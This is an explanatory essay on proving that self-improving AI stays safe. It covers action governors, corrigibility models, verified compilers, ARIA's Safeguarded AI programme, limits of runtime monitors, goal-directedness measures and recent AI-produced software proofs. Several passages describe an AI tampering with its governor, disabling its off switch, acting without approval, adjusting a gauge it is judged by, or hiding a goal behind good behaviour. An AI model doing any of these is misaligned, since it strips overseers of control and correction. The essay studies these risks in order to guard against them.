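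If the gate measures safety instead of performance, it guarantees only that nothing bad happens within the time limit. A gate that tests tank controllers for 1,000 steps will accept one that first overfills the tank at step 1,001. Moser and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that interact with an environment, but only under three further conditions, which a board game can meet and a city cannot: there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the agent's computation at each step has a limit, and the gate can compute the exact probability of every outcome.

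### A governor that every successor keeps

The water tank governor's guarantee has no time limit, because the governor checks actions one at a time. Jilk would install such a governor as the last component before the signals that drive the machinery. If the rule forbids a proposed action, the governor can try each possible action in turn until it finds a permitted one.

When Jilk extended this to successors, he required their inputs and outputs to keep the same meaning. Suppose a new version of the tank's controller has a gauge that reads in feet. The governor still keeps the reading between 1 and 9, but 1 foot is about 0.3 metres, so the water can now fall far below the minimum of 1 metre. A more powerful pump could cause a similar failure, because each signal would move more water than the governor's rule allows for. Jilk therefore expected each project to need its own governor, and a new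 rule whenever its sensors or machinery changed.

Keeping the governor also means preventing the agent from tampering with it. The pump has no way to alter the governor, so the tank's rule doesn't mention tampering. An AI that writes software and hires contractors has many ways to do so, and the rule would have to forbid them all, but there may be no algorithm that can recognise every one. Designers could instead put the governor on a separate chip that no output of the AI can reach. That is practical for an AI that acts through a few known channels, but much less so for one with internet access.

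An AI under these conditions can improve how it chooses actions without limit. It can't gain new senses or powers until people write and verify a new rule, although those may be the improvements its owners want most.

Another option is to fix the values that every successor inherits. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* applies this to corrigibility, or remaining open to correction and shutdown. A corrigible agent does its job under four constraints: it must shut down when asked, not interfere with its off switch, not try to get itself switched off, and create only successors that also accept shutdown.

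In Nayebi's model, an assistant can propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, disable its off switch and act without approval, or shut itself down. It receives separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on the less important ones can make up for a failure to wait.

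For example, suppose the weights are 10 for waiting for approval, 8 for preserving the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for reversibility and 1 for the task, whose score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the score for waiting from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined, and disabling the switch would not raise its switch score, so it waits.

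Nayebi's Theorem 3 extends this to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned the five scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly. This holds only if the number of rounds is finite, the errors are bounded and every successor inherits the values. Guaranteeing that people benefit overall also requires a person who shuts the agent down whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutdown.

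These assumptions are more restrictive than they sound. As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, each round counts for γ times as much as the one before. The theorem requires the safety margin for reversibility to be greater than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the highest possible total score in a round. That margin is never more than the fourth weight, and the conditions on the weights make S more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. The agent therefore gives events two rounds ahead less than 1% of the weight it gives the present.

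The limit on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. Since γ is below 0.1, this factor is more than 11 for two rounds and more than a billion for ten. Over ten rounds, the theorem would therefore guarantee something only if the agent's errors were smaller than about a billionth of its safety margins. The result is much stronger for a single round, but a single round involves no successors.

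The theorem also assumes what matters most for self-improvement, because the model defines the action that creates a successor as one that copies the agent's values. Nayebi adds an incentive to keep those values by counting any change to them as an irreversible effect. If an attacker overwrites the values anyway, no algorithm can decide in general whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proposes checking such agents over a limited number of steps, which a verifier could do quickly using random sampling. The developer could prove that an agent had passed without revealing its code. However, sampling can't distinguish a risk of zero from a very small one.

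### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves. A compiler that produces faster code can then produce a faster copy of itself. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes this as a test case for safe self-improvement, because the requirement is clear and researchers can study it now at little risk.

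The requirement is that, for every source program and every input, the machine code gives the same output as the source code would. Suppose people have proved that the compiler's source code describes a correct compiler, and that the first running copy is correct. The rest follows by induction:

- The first copy is correct, so when it compiles the compiler's source code, the new copy does what that source code describes.
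- The source code describes a correct compiler, so the new copy is correct and can compile the next one.

Anyone who improves the source code has to prove that the new version is correct, but they don't have to examine the machine code. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because people outside the chain supply the proof.

An ordinary compiler soon stops improving in this way. The new copy makes the same choices as the old one, only faster, so the next copy is identical. The proposed compiler would search through many possible translations on many processors at once. It would have more room to improve, because a faster copy can consider more translations in the same time. The verified compiler CakeML has already compiled itself, but verified compilers so far do relatively little searching or parallel computing.

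The example also includes a version of the danger people fear from AI, a hidden flaw that passes from one generation to the next. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how to hide such a flaw in a compiler. An attacker modifies the compiler to insert a secret entrance whenever it compiles a certain program, and to insert the modification whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then deletes the modification from the source code. Every later compiler has the flaw, but nobody can find it by reading the source code. A proof that the running copy is correct rules this out, because a program with a secret entrance doesn't behave as its source code describes.

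But the proof covers only what the requirement mentions. Many translations of a program are correct, and a compiler may choose any of them. If it serves several customers, its choice could reveal one customer's confidential code to another, and so could the time it takes to answer. Under the proposal, designers would draw up a set of acceptable behaviours, each specified exactly, and let the system choose among them only once. The proposal's author has worked on a similar method for proving that compilers don't introduce leaks through timing.

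Compilers are an unusually favourable case because the source code specifies exactly what the machine code must do. The same approach could cover an AI that rewrites itself to give the same answers faster or with less memory. An AI that becomes wiser has to give different answers, so its developers need another requirement for the new version to meet.

### Proofs between the AI and the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building proofs into the machines that an AI would need to do harm. In *Provably safe systems*, they describe hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, and devices that check each action against formal rules before carrying it out. Other rules govern how people may change these rules, for example by a vote.

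One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. Under their proposal, the AI that designs molecules would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for people. Chips would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesis machines would not make the virus, and drones would not take off to spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply these safeguards first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

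This plan is appealing because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. An AI can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program is safe.

The plan has two large drawbacks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. The plan also requires a global standard, because anyone with a powerful computer that lacked the checks could run whatever they liked.

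*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the environment responds to the AI's actions, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

A world model can account for the leak that made the original governor fail. The governor's proof assumed that only the pump changed the level, but the tank also lost 10 centimetres per step. The world model now includes a loss of between 0 and 10 centimetres after each pump action. The specification still requires the level to stay between 1 and 9 metres, so the governor leaves room for the leak by permitting a change d only if x + d is between 1.1 and 9 metres. Doing nothing is no longer always safe, so when the governor blocks a change and the level is below 5 metres,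 it raises the water by 10 centimetres instead. From any level in range, the pump then leaves the water between 1.1 and 9 metres, and the leak can't lower it below 1 metre.

This proof holds for every leak of up to 10 centimetres, steady or not. A world model can therefore be vague and still support a guarantee, but the governor has to block more actions as the model gets vaguer. If the real tank can lose 15 centimetres, the proof again doesn't apply to it.

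### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has tried to put this framework into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

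The plan changed before it reached that point. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple now expected many of them to appear without ARIA's help, so the agency cancelled the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

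ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems, which were meant to show that people could get the benefits of AI through a safer route than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had ruled that out. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, added in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

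A smaller change came in August 2026, when ARIA moved the research area that Dalrymple defined in 2023 into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA said that the area's remit continued in full and that no active funding was affected. The programme will run until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical work as closed, including a project on the learning theory of AI safety, while an Oxford project on certifying AI agents remains active.

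The main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Further teams can apply through ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They would work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. Teams must clearly state each proof's assumptions and the attacks it covers.

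AI's main role in this work is to produce proofs, mostly about ordinary software. ARIA still hopes to move on to power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions, since small trusted programs can check the proofs. The programme is designed so that nobody has to trust the AI agents blindly, but she acknowledges that how much they can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. None of the work is intended to prove that a self-improving AI will keep its goal.

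### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and Tegmark's replies

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticised several of these plans. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing whether programs have stated properties, and he supports formal verification as one safety method among many. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) addressed some of the same points but didn't reply to him directly.

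Hatfield-Dodds first objects that neural networks are far too large to verify, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Verifiers could simplify the task by treating the model's rounded numbers as exact, but he considers the resulting proofs irrelevant to the real model, which has rounding errors. Tegmark largely avoids this problem by not deploying the networks. He wants people to write a specification and have AI produce both the code and the proof, which his group had managed on 27% to 82% of test problems, depending on the programming language. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write a program they could verify instead of making him steer the rocket.

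Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Cats can't write down any of what they know, people can write down a modest part, and a superintelligent AI might manage much more. His success rates don't test this conjecture, because they come from problems that already had a specification. Nobody has a specification for recognising a friend's face or writing a tactful letter. For skills like these, developers would have to either run the network without a proof or not use it.

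Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the guaranteed safe AI framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time examining specific threats directly. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. That standard makes the objection harder to answer, because the proof would need an accurate physical description of everything that could cause the harm.

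Hatfield-Dodds's main example is DNA synthesis. He estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* likewise recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

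A more modest requirement would be that a DNA synthesizer make only sequences with a valid digital signature from a safety authority. Engineers could plausibly verify the signature check, and biologists would decide which sequences to approve using their current methods. This would not prove that the DNA is harmless, but it could stop an AI from bypassing the biologists' decision if the hardware resists tampering.

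Finally, Hatfield-Dodds thinks that building only tools and no agents is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, to write a robot's next commands. Under the plan in *Provably safe systems*, neither the computer nor the robot would run the loop without a proof that it was safe. But this works only if nobody can obtain powerful hardware without the checks. Ammann no longer counts on timely international agreement even about gatekeepers, which would be a smaller step than controlling all such hardware.

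## From a proved property to a goal pursued in the world

Showing that a governor can keep a water level in range, or that a verified compiler can produce correct copies of itself, does not prove that a system pursues a goal. Strong verification would have to prove that, but "it pursues goal G" can mean several things, and a proof of one may not establish the others.

### Aims, actions and outcomes

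Jilk complained that writers on AI safety often blur the distinction between what an agent intends, what it does and what happens as a result. A proof that the pump's controller "pursues the goal of keeping the water in range" could be about any of the three:

- Aims: the controller contains this goal and always chooses the option that, according to its own information, serves the goal best.
- Actions: the controller always sends the pump the right signal for the gauge readings it has received.
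- Outcomes: the water in the tank really does stay between 1 and 9 metres.

Each can hold while the next fails. Suppose the controller has the right goal and correctly decides to raise the water, but a bug in the code that turns decisions into signals swaps "raise" and "lower", so it lowers the water instead. If engineers fix the bug, the gauge might still stick at 5 metres while the tank leaks. The controller then does nothing, which is the right response to that reading, and the tank runs dry. If they repair the gauge as well, the level stays in range, but the town still has no water if somebody has closed the valve on its supply pipe. The system then meets its specification, but the specification was wrong.

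Good outcomes don't require good aims either. A controller that aims to flood the town will still keep the water level in range if its commands must pass through a sound governor.

People care mainly about outcomes, but there are two reasons to prove something about a system's aims. First, such a proof may not need a model of the world, as a proof about outcomes does. Second, an aim can still apply to a successor when a rule for actions no longer works. A new gauge or a stronger pump can make such a rule fail, but an aim such as "keep the town supplied" would still apply if a successor replaced the pump with a canal. Friendliness concerns what happens to people, though, so anyone with a proof about aims still has to show what outcomes those aims would lead to.

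### Safety and liveness

For actions and outcomes, computer scientists have an exact theory of what a requirement can be. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions, namely those that meet the requirement. A program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. Two kinds of property matter most:

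- A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If an execution violates it, there is a definite point after which no continuation could put things right.
- A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. However an execution begins, some continuation would still satisfy it.

"The water never leaves the range" is a safety property, because once the level reaches 9.5 metres, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The town eventually gets water" is a liveness property, because even after a thousand dry years the water could still arrive tomorrow. The agent in the procrastination paradox violates a liveness property by never pressing its button.

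Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For any property P, let S contain every execution for which, at each point, some continuation would satisfy P. Let L contain every execution that is in P or outside S. An execution in both S and L must be in P. S is a safety property because an execution falls outside it only by reaching a definite point after which no continuation satisfies P. L is a liveness property because every beginning has a continuation in L. Either some continuation satisfies P, or none does, in which case every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

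The two halves need different proofs. A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, as in the tank example, while a liveness proof usually relies on a quantity that keeps decreasing but can't decrease forever. If the pump has to raise the water from 2 metres to 8 and adds at least half a metre per step, at most twelve steps remain at the start, at most eleven after the first step, and so on down to zero. A self-improving AI needs a liveness proof too. Without one, it might follow every safety rule but keep improving itself forever and never start the task people built it for.

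In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which requirements a monitor can enforce by checking each step of a running system and halting it if it is about to break a rule. Because a monitor can't use information about future steps, it can enforce only safety properties. In one of his examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

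Some safety properties also can't be enforced by a monitor that halts the system. "Nobody waits longer than 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds can't be undone, but after the monitor halts the system, time keeps passing and the user is still waiting. Schneider notes that a limit of 60 program steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

A governor that can add its own actions can do more. For example, it could open the valve to the town whenever the controller had left it closed for an hour. This works because opening a valve is simple, but a governor that could do the friendly thing whenever an AI failed to would have to be a friendly AI itself. The governors that people know how to build can therefore enforce some of the prohibitions that friendliness involves but provide very little of the help it requires.

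Pursuing a goal often involves both kinds of property, but maximising expected utility is neither. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance of heavy rain, so the controller lowers the water to make room for it. The rain doesn't come and the town runs short. Lowering the water may still have been the best choice, but nobody can tell from that one execution, because that depends on what else might have happened and what other policies would have achieved. Maximising expected utility isn't a property at all in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since they require that each execution meet or fail a property independently of the others. Schneider gives a similar example from security. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different. No monitor of his kind can enforce such a requirement exactly. A proof might still establish it, because a proof can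 cover all of a program's possible executions before anyone runs it.

### Verifying what an agent believes and intends

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose to verify aims. They worked on robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft whose designs have three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware. The middle layer is a control system, such as an autopilot, that handles continuous movement and may include neural networks. The top layer is a small program, called the agent, that makes the high-level choices. They propose testing the hardware, analysing the control layer with mathematics and simulations, and formally verifying only the agent.

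The agent's program consists of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a list, such as "the area is empty", and an intention is a goal that the agent is actively pursuing. A logical formula can refer to beliefs and intentions directly. A model checker then explores every possible run of the program. If a sensor might or might not report something, the model checker checks both cases, so nobody has to predict how the world will behave.

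The requirement therefore has to be about the agent's beliefs. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) prove that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Liveness changes in the same way, from "something good eventually happens" to "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". A further rule is that the agent never intends to achieve a goal if it believes that achieving it would lead to something bad.

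One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. That belief may be wrong, because the robot's sensors can miss a person under the rubble. If the designers also assume that the sensors always detect people, they can prove the stronger claim that the robot either finds someone or the area really is empty.

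The researchers proved that if a satellite believes it has left its path, it will form the intention to return. They could not prove that it always believes it is on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. A failed attempt at another proof exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once if a new order arrived while it was correcting its course.

Jilk illustrates the objection with a deliberately silly design. Developers put a component inside a large AI that can output either "I will choose a good action" or "I will choose a bad action", and they program it always to output the first. They can easily prove that it does, so the AI has "provably good intentions", but its actions depend on all the code outside that component. Jilk places the boundary between the AI and the outside world at the point where the computer's last output becomes a physical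 signal. A proof about something deeper inside treats the rest of the AI's code as if it were part of the outside world.

He thought the work of Fisher and colleagues was less empty than this but left out the hard part, which is how the system interprets what it perceives and carries out what it decides. For example, the rule "never kill a human" requires somebody to tell the agent what counts as killing. A list of methods will be incomplete, and an agent that gains from a death will find a method that isn't on it. A general rule against causing a death has a similar problem, because somebody then has to define "cause".

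Fisher and colleagues claim less than Jilk's criticism suggests. They say their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects, and they list the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate matter for others to analyse. They also argue that the smaller guarantee is worth having. People judge a pilot by whether he considered all his information and made the safest choice he could see. Aircraft certification authorities usually assume that pilots mean well, whereas engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. If an accident happens, the proof shows that the agent did not knowingly choose it.

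Jilk is right about general AI, though, because of the control layer. For a satellite, engineers can prove separately that the command "go to the path" brings it to the path, and then combine the two results. Nobody has a comparable theorem for the command "improve the town's water supply", which an AI might carry out through thousands of emails, contracts and lines of code. The agent must also stay small. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fisher said that verifying very large agents is probably infeasible, and that his team leaves planning to the lower layers and has the agent choose among the resulting plans. If a general AI were built this way, most of its intelligence would be outside the verified part.

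Self-improvement adds another problem. In the proof about the rescue robot, "found a survivor" is a label that the lower layers switch on or off. If a successor retrains the vision system so that the label also comes on for shop dummies, the proof is still valid, because it doesn't depend on what the label refers to, but the robot will leave after finding only a dummy.

### Goals that a theorem can name

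A proof about an agent's goal needs a formal expression of that goal. An explicit utility function is already a formula or a piece of code, so it can appear directly in a theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the standard definition. The agent has a world-model, which assigns probabilities to states of the world, to the agent's observations in each state and to the effects of its actions. The world-model and a policy, π, together determine the probability, Q(τ), of each complete course of events, τ. The utility function assigns each course of events a number, u(τ). To pursue u is to follow the policy that maximises expected utility, which is the sum of Q(τ) × u(τ) over all possible courses of events.

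Every term in this definition is exact, so the definition can appear in a theorem. The results about the Gödel machine and realistic agents both rely on a utility function of this kind. But the probabilities come from the agent's own world-model, which may be false. In Levine's example, a drone's goal is to deliver a pizza, but its map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone pursues its goal perfectly and leaves the pizza on the highway because the map is wrong.

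A second way to write a goal, which Levine takes from neuroscience, is as a probability distribution over the observations the agent prefers. For example, an animal that expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it acts to make its prediction come true. The two kinds of goal are mathematically close because the logarithm of the preferred probabilities can serve as a utility function. A goal about observations is risky for safety because a faulty sensor can satisfy it. If the goal is for the gauge to read 5 metres, a gauge stuck at 5 metres meets it even when the reading is wrong.

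A trained neural network contains billions of numbers, and no known subset of them is "the goal". The reward function that developers used in training is an unreliable substitute. Levine warns that a trained system often doesn't adopt that reward as its own aim, especially in conditions unlike those in training. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then the agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. To apply their theorem to a network, someone would first have to prove that the network's preferences meet the conditions, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function in the network.

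Watching what the network does can't fill the gap completely, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. The drone that leaves a pizza on the highway may want to feed a customer and have a bad map, or want to block the highway and have a good one. If observers know either the goal or the beliefs, they can learn a lot about the other. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt for the case where they know the goal. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. Experimenters control the probability that the condition is present, and raise it until the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect equal results from both, which gives an equation for its estimates of how well they work. Enough experiments of this kind reveal the agent's causal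 model of everything that affects its goal, if it performs nearly optimally in all of them. To verify friendliness, however, observers would have to discover the goal without assuming that they already know the beliefs.

### Measuring whether a system has a goal

Some researchers have tried to define what it means to have a goal in terms of prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. The first assumes that the system is optimising a given utility function, with whatever level of competence fits best. The second assumes that it acts at random. The more accurate the first prediction is compared with the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

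Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A random prediction gives each direction a probability of 50%, for an average score of −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese scores −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69.

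So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure counts reliably minimising a utility function as much as reliably maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would correct this. They also extend the measure to cases where the utility function is unknown, by searching a class of functions for the one that best predicts behaviour.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. It shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and the result depends on the modeler's choices. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still come if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow. These different goals all predict the same run through the maze. The measure also assumes a single agent in an otherwise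 passive world. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

They also have doubts about looking inside the system. In the work they discuss, researchers trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity, using examples they had labelled as more or less goal-directed. The classifier may find a real pattern, but what it counts as goal-directed depends on the researchers' idea of a goal.

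*The Veto Variable* (2026) is more favourable to the formal measures because they at least make the interpretation explicit. However, it accepts the same limit, that a high score shows that behaviour fits the maximisation of some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own. This does little harm when predicting a system under familiar conditions, but it is a serious problem for verification. "Keep the level in range" and "keep the gauge reading in range" predict the same actions while the gauge works, but different actions once the AI learns to adjust the gauge.

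Greater ability makes the problem worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that what an agent values is an arbitrary choice, so the agent needs a persistent internal state to keep track of it. If that is right, a proof about a neural network's aims could be a proof about this state. Researchers would have to locate the state in any given network, translate it into a formula, and show that it controls what the network does. Until they can, they can prove claims only about the network's outputs, which are its actions.

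### Writing down friendliness

Even if researchers solved this problem and could read the exact goal of any AI, they would still need to specify a goal to compare it with. Even for ordinary software, engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code, as Russell and colleagues note.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to their article, suggests imagining a utility function that contains an entire body of law. Even a literal translation was far beyond what was possible at the time, and it would have worked badly, because legislators expect judges to apply the law flexibly, case by case. Ethics has the same problem, and it has no statute book to translate. The survey reports that some safety researchers think any moral theory written out in full will be incomplete and will have perverse consequences outside the conditions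 its authors had in mind. A self-improving AI would probably create such conditions.

A prohibition has to cover every way of breaking it, which makes it harder to write than it looks. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message, and a large system may have many, some of them deep in its code. "Do not deceive people" would need a definition that covered every way of deceiving them, including ways that only a more intelligent successor would think of.

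Alternatively, the AI could learn what people value, for example by inferring it from their choices. A learned goal could capture much that nobody knows how to write down. But if the AI stores what it has learned in a neural network, the goal again has no agreed formal description. Developers can therefore prove things about an explicit goal that is probably wrong, or use a learned goal that may be closer to right but about which they can prove little.

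A compromise would be to freeze the learned part and include it in full in the specification, which would then be "maximise the score that this particular network gives to the outcome". A theorem can refer to that, since a fixed network is an exact mathematical function. But a powerful optimiser will look for the outcomes with the highest scores, and the network may score some of these too highly by mistake, in which case the proof would establish that the AI pursues them anyway.

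AI could also write the specification, drafting it at much greater length and in more detail than people could manage and asking them about doubtful cases. People would then have to establish that the draft means what they want. Levine describes a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The mathematician can discover this by comparing two short formulas. For friendliness, people would have to compare a document of perhaps a million lines with an idea they can't state. If the same AI writes both the specification and the program, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof that the program meets the specification will succeed without revealing it.

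### Modelling the physical and human world

An AI acts by sending signals, so even a perfect specification of good outcomes has to be connected to those signals. The survey on robust and beneficial AI calls for a general theory that links formal specifications to physical states of affairs. Jilk argues that the connection can never be certain, because a verifier would need a complete model of the world to work out which actions lead to good outcomes. Physics is incomplete, and small errors in predicting the motion of even three bodies under gravity can grow until the forecast is useless. An AI will also deal with people, and models of psychology and society are much worse than those of physics.

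The argument about physics would also rule out guarantees about bridges. As with the leaking tank, a guarantee needs true bounds, not an exact prediction. Engineers design bridges using bounds on the wind, without forecasting each gust.

It is hard to find bounds on human behaviour that are both true and useful. Suppose an AI is about to publish advice on saving water for a town of 20,000. Some readers will ignore or misread it, and one might do something nobody has thought of. If the world-model allows every possible human reaction, it includes a panic, and a governor that must rule out panics will block everything the AI tries to publish. If the model leaves out reactions that seem unlikely, the proof depends on a guess about human behaviour. Probabilities help a little, since the governor could instead require the chance of a panic to be below one in a million, but somebody then has to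 justify the number for a kind of message that nobody has sent before.

Dennis and colleagues avoid modelling the world partly because, they warn, the assumptions in a detailed simulation end up deep inside the code, where the people relying on the guarantee may never see them and even the modellers may lose track of them. They prefer to prove a smaller theorem and state any assumptions about the world separately, as logical formulas that someone can question.

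A self-improving AI raises another difficulty, because its successors will probably understand the world better than the people who wrote the specification. The specification will use the concepts of the first world-model, and a later model may divide the world up differently. If the goal refers to "the town's water supply" and the successor's model contains only pressures, flows and contracts, something must determine which combinations of these count as the water supply. Levine presents it as an open mathematical question whether the concepts of one model can always be translated into those of another that makes the same predictions. He describes a first answer by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who found conditions that guarantee a translation, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Their result covers models that make the same predictions, but a successor would adopt a new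 model mainly because it predicted better than the old one.

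## What has been formally verified so far

Nobody has proved that a capable AI pursues a particular goal, whether in a single version or through a series of rewrites. Engineers have mostly proved properties of ordinary software. Until recently, each large proof took experts years, but in 2026 AI systems began writing millions of lines of such proofs. The existing proofs are therefore very different from those MIRI and Jilk knew, although the properties proved are of much the same kind.

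### Proofs about ordinary software

The standard example is seL4, which Russell and colleagues cited. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel to be formally verified, in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that the C code does only what its specification permits. Since the specification permits no crashes, the kernel can't crash. The original proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the processor all worked correctly.

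In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a much larger set of proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to check whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the property each test checks into a formal statement about every input, which Claude then had to prove.

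According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could not have established this. The proofs took a few weeks.

The proofs also depend on a model of the machine, in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover multithreaded programs, programs that load other code as they run, or faulty hardware. In some cases Claude had to patch the library before proving the theorem, so the theorem holds for the patched version and not for copies already in use.

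Even within these limits, never crashing is a weak property. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. A decompression library proven not to crash could still return the wrong file every time.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. This part of the project goes further because it shows that the code produces correct results, which was possible to prove because a standard existed.

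Python has no such standard, which made another part of the project harder. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the language and verified, by proof, that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. The description could only be validated by testing. The new interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs and differed on roughly 850. OpenNET says these were known edge cases.

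The proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody will read them all, but people need to trust only the small program that checks them, the model of the machine and the statements proved.

Google DeepMind took on more demanding requirements a few weeks later. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified parts of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The verified properties include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's keys today still can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. The proofs apply to the machine code of the existing, unmodified library.

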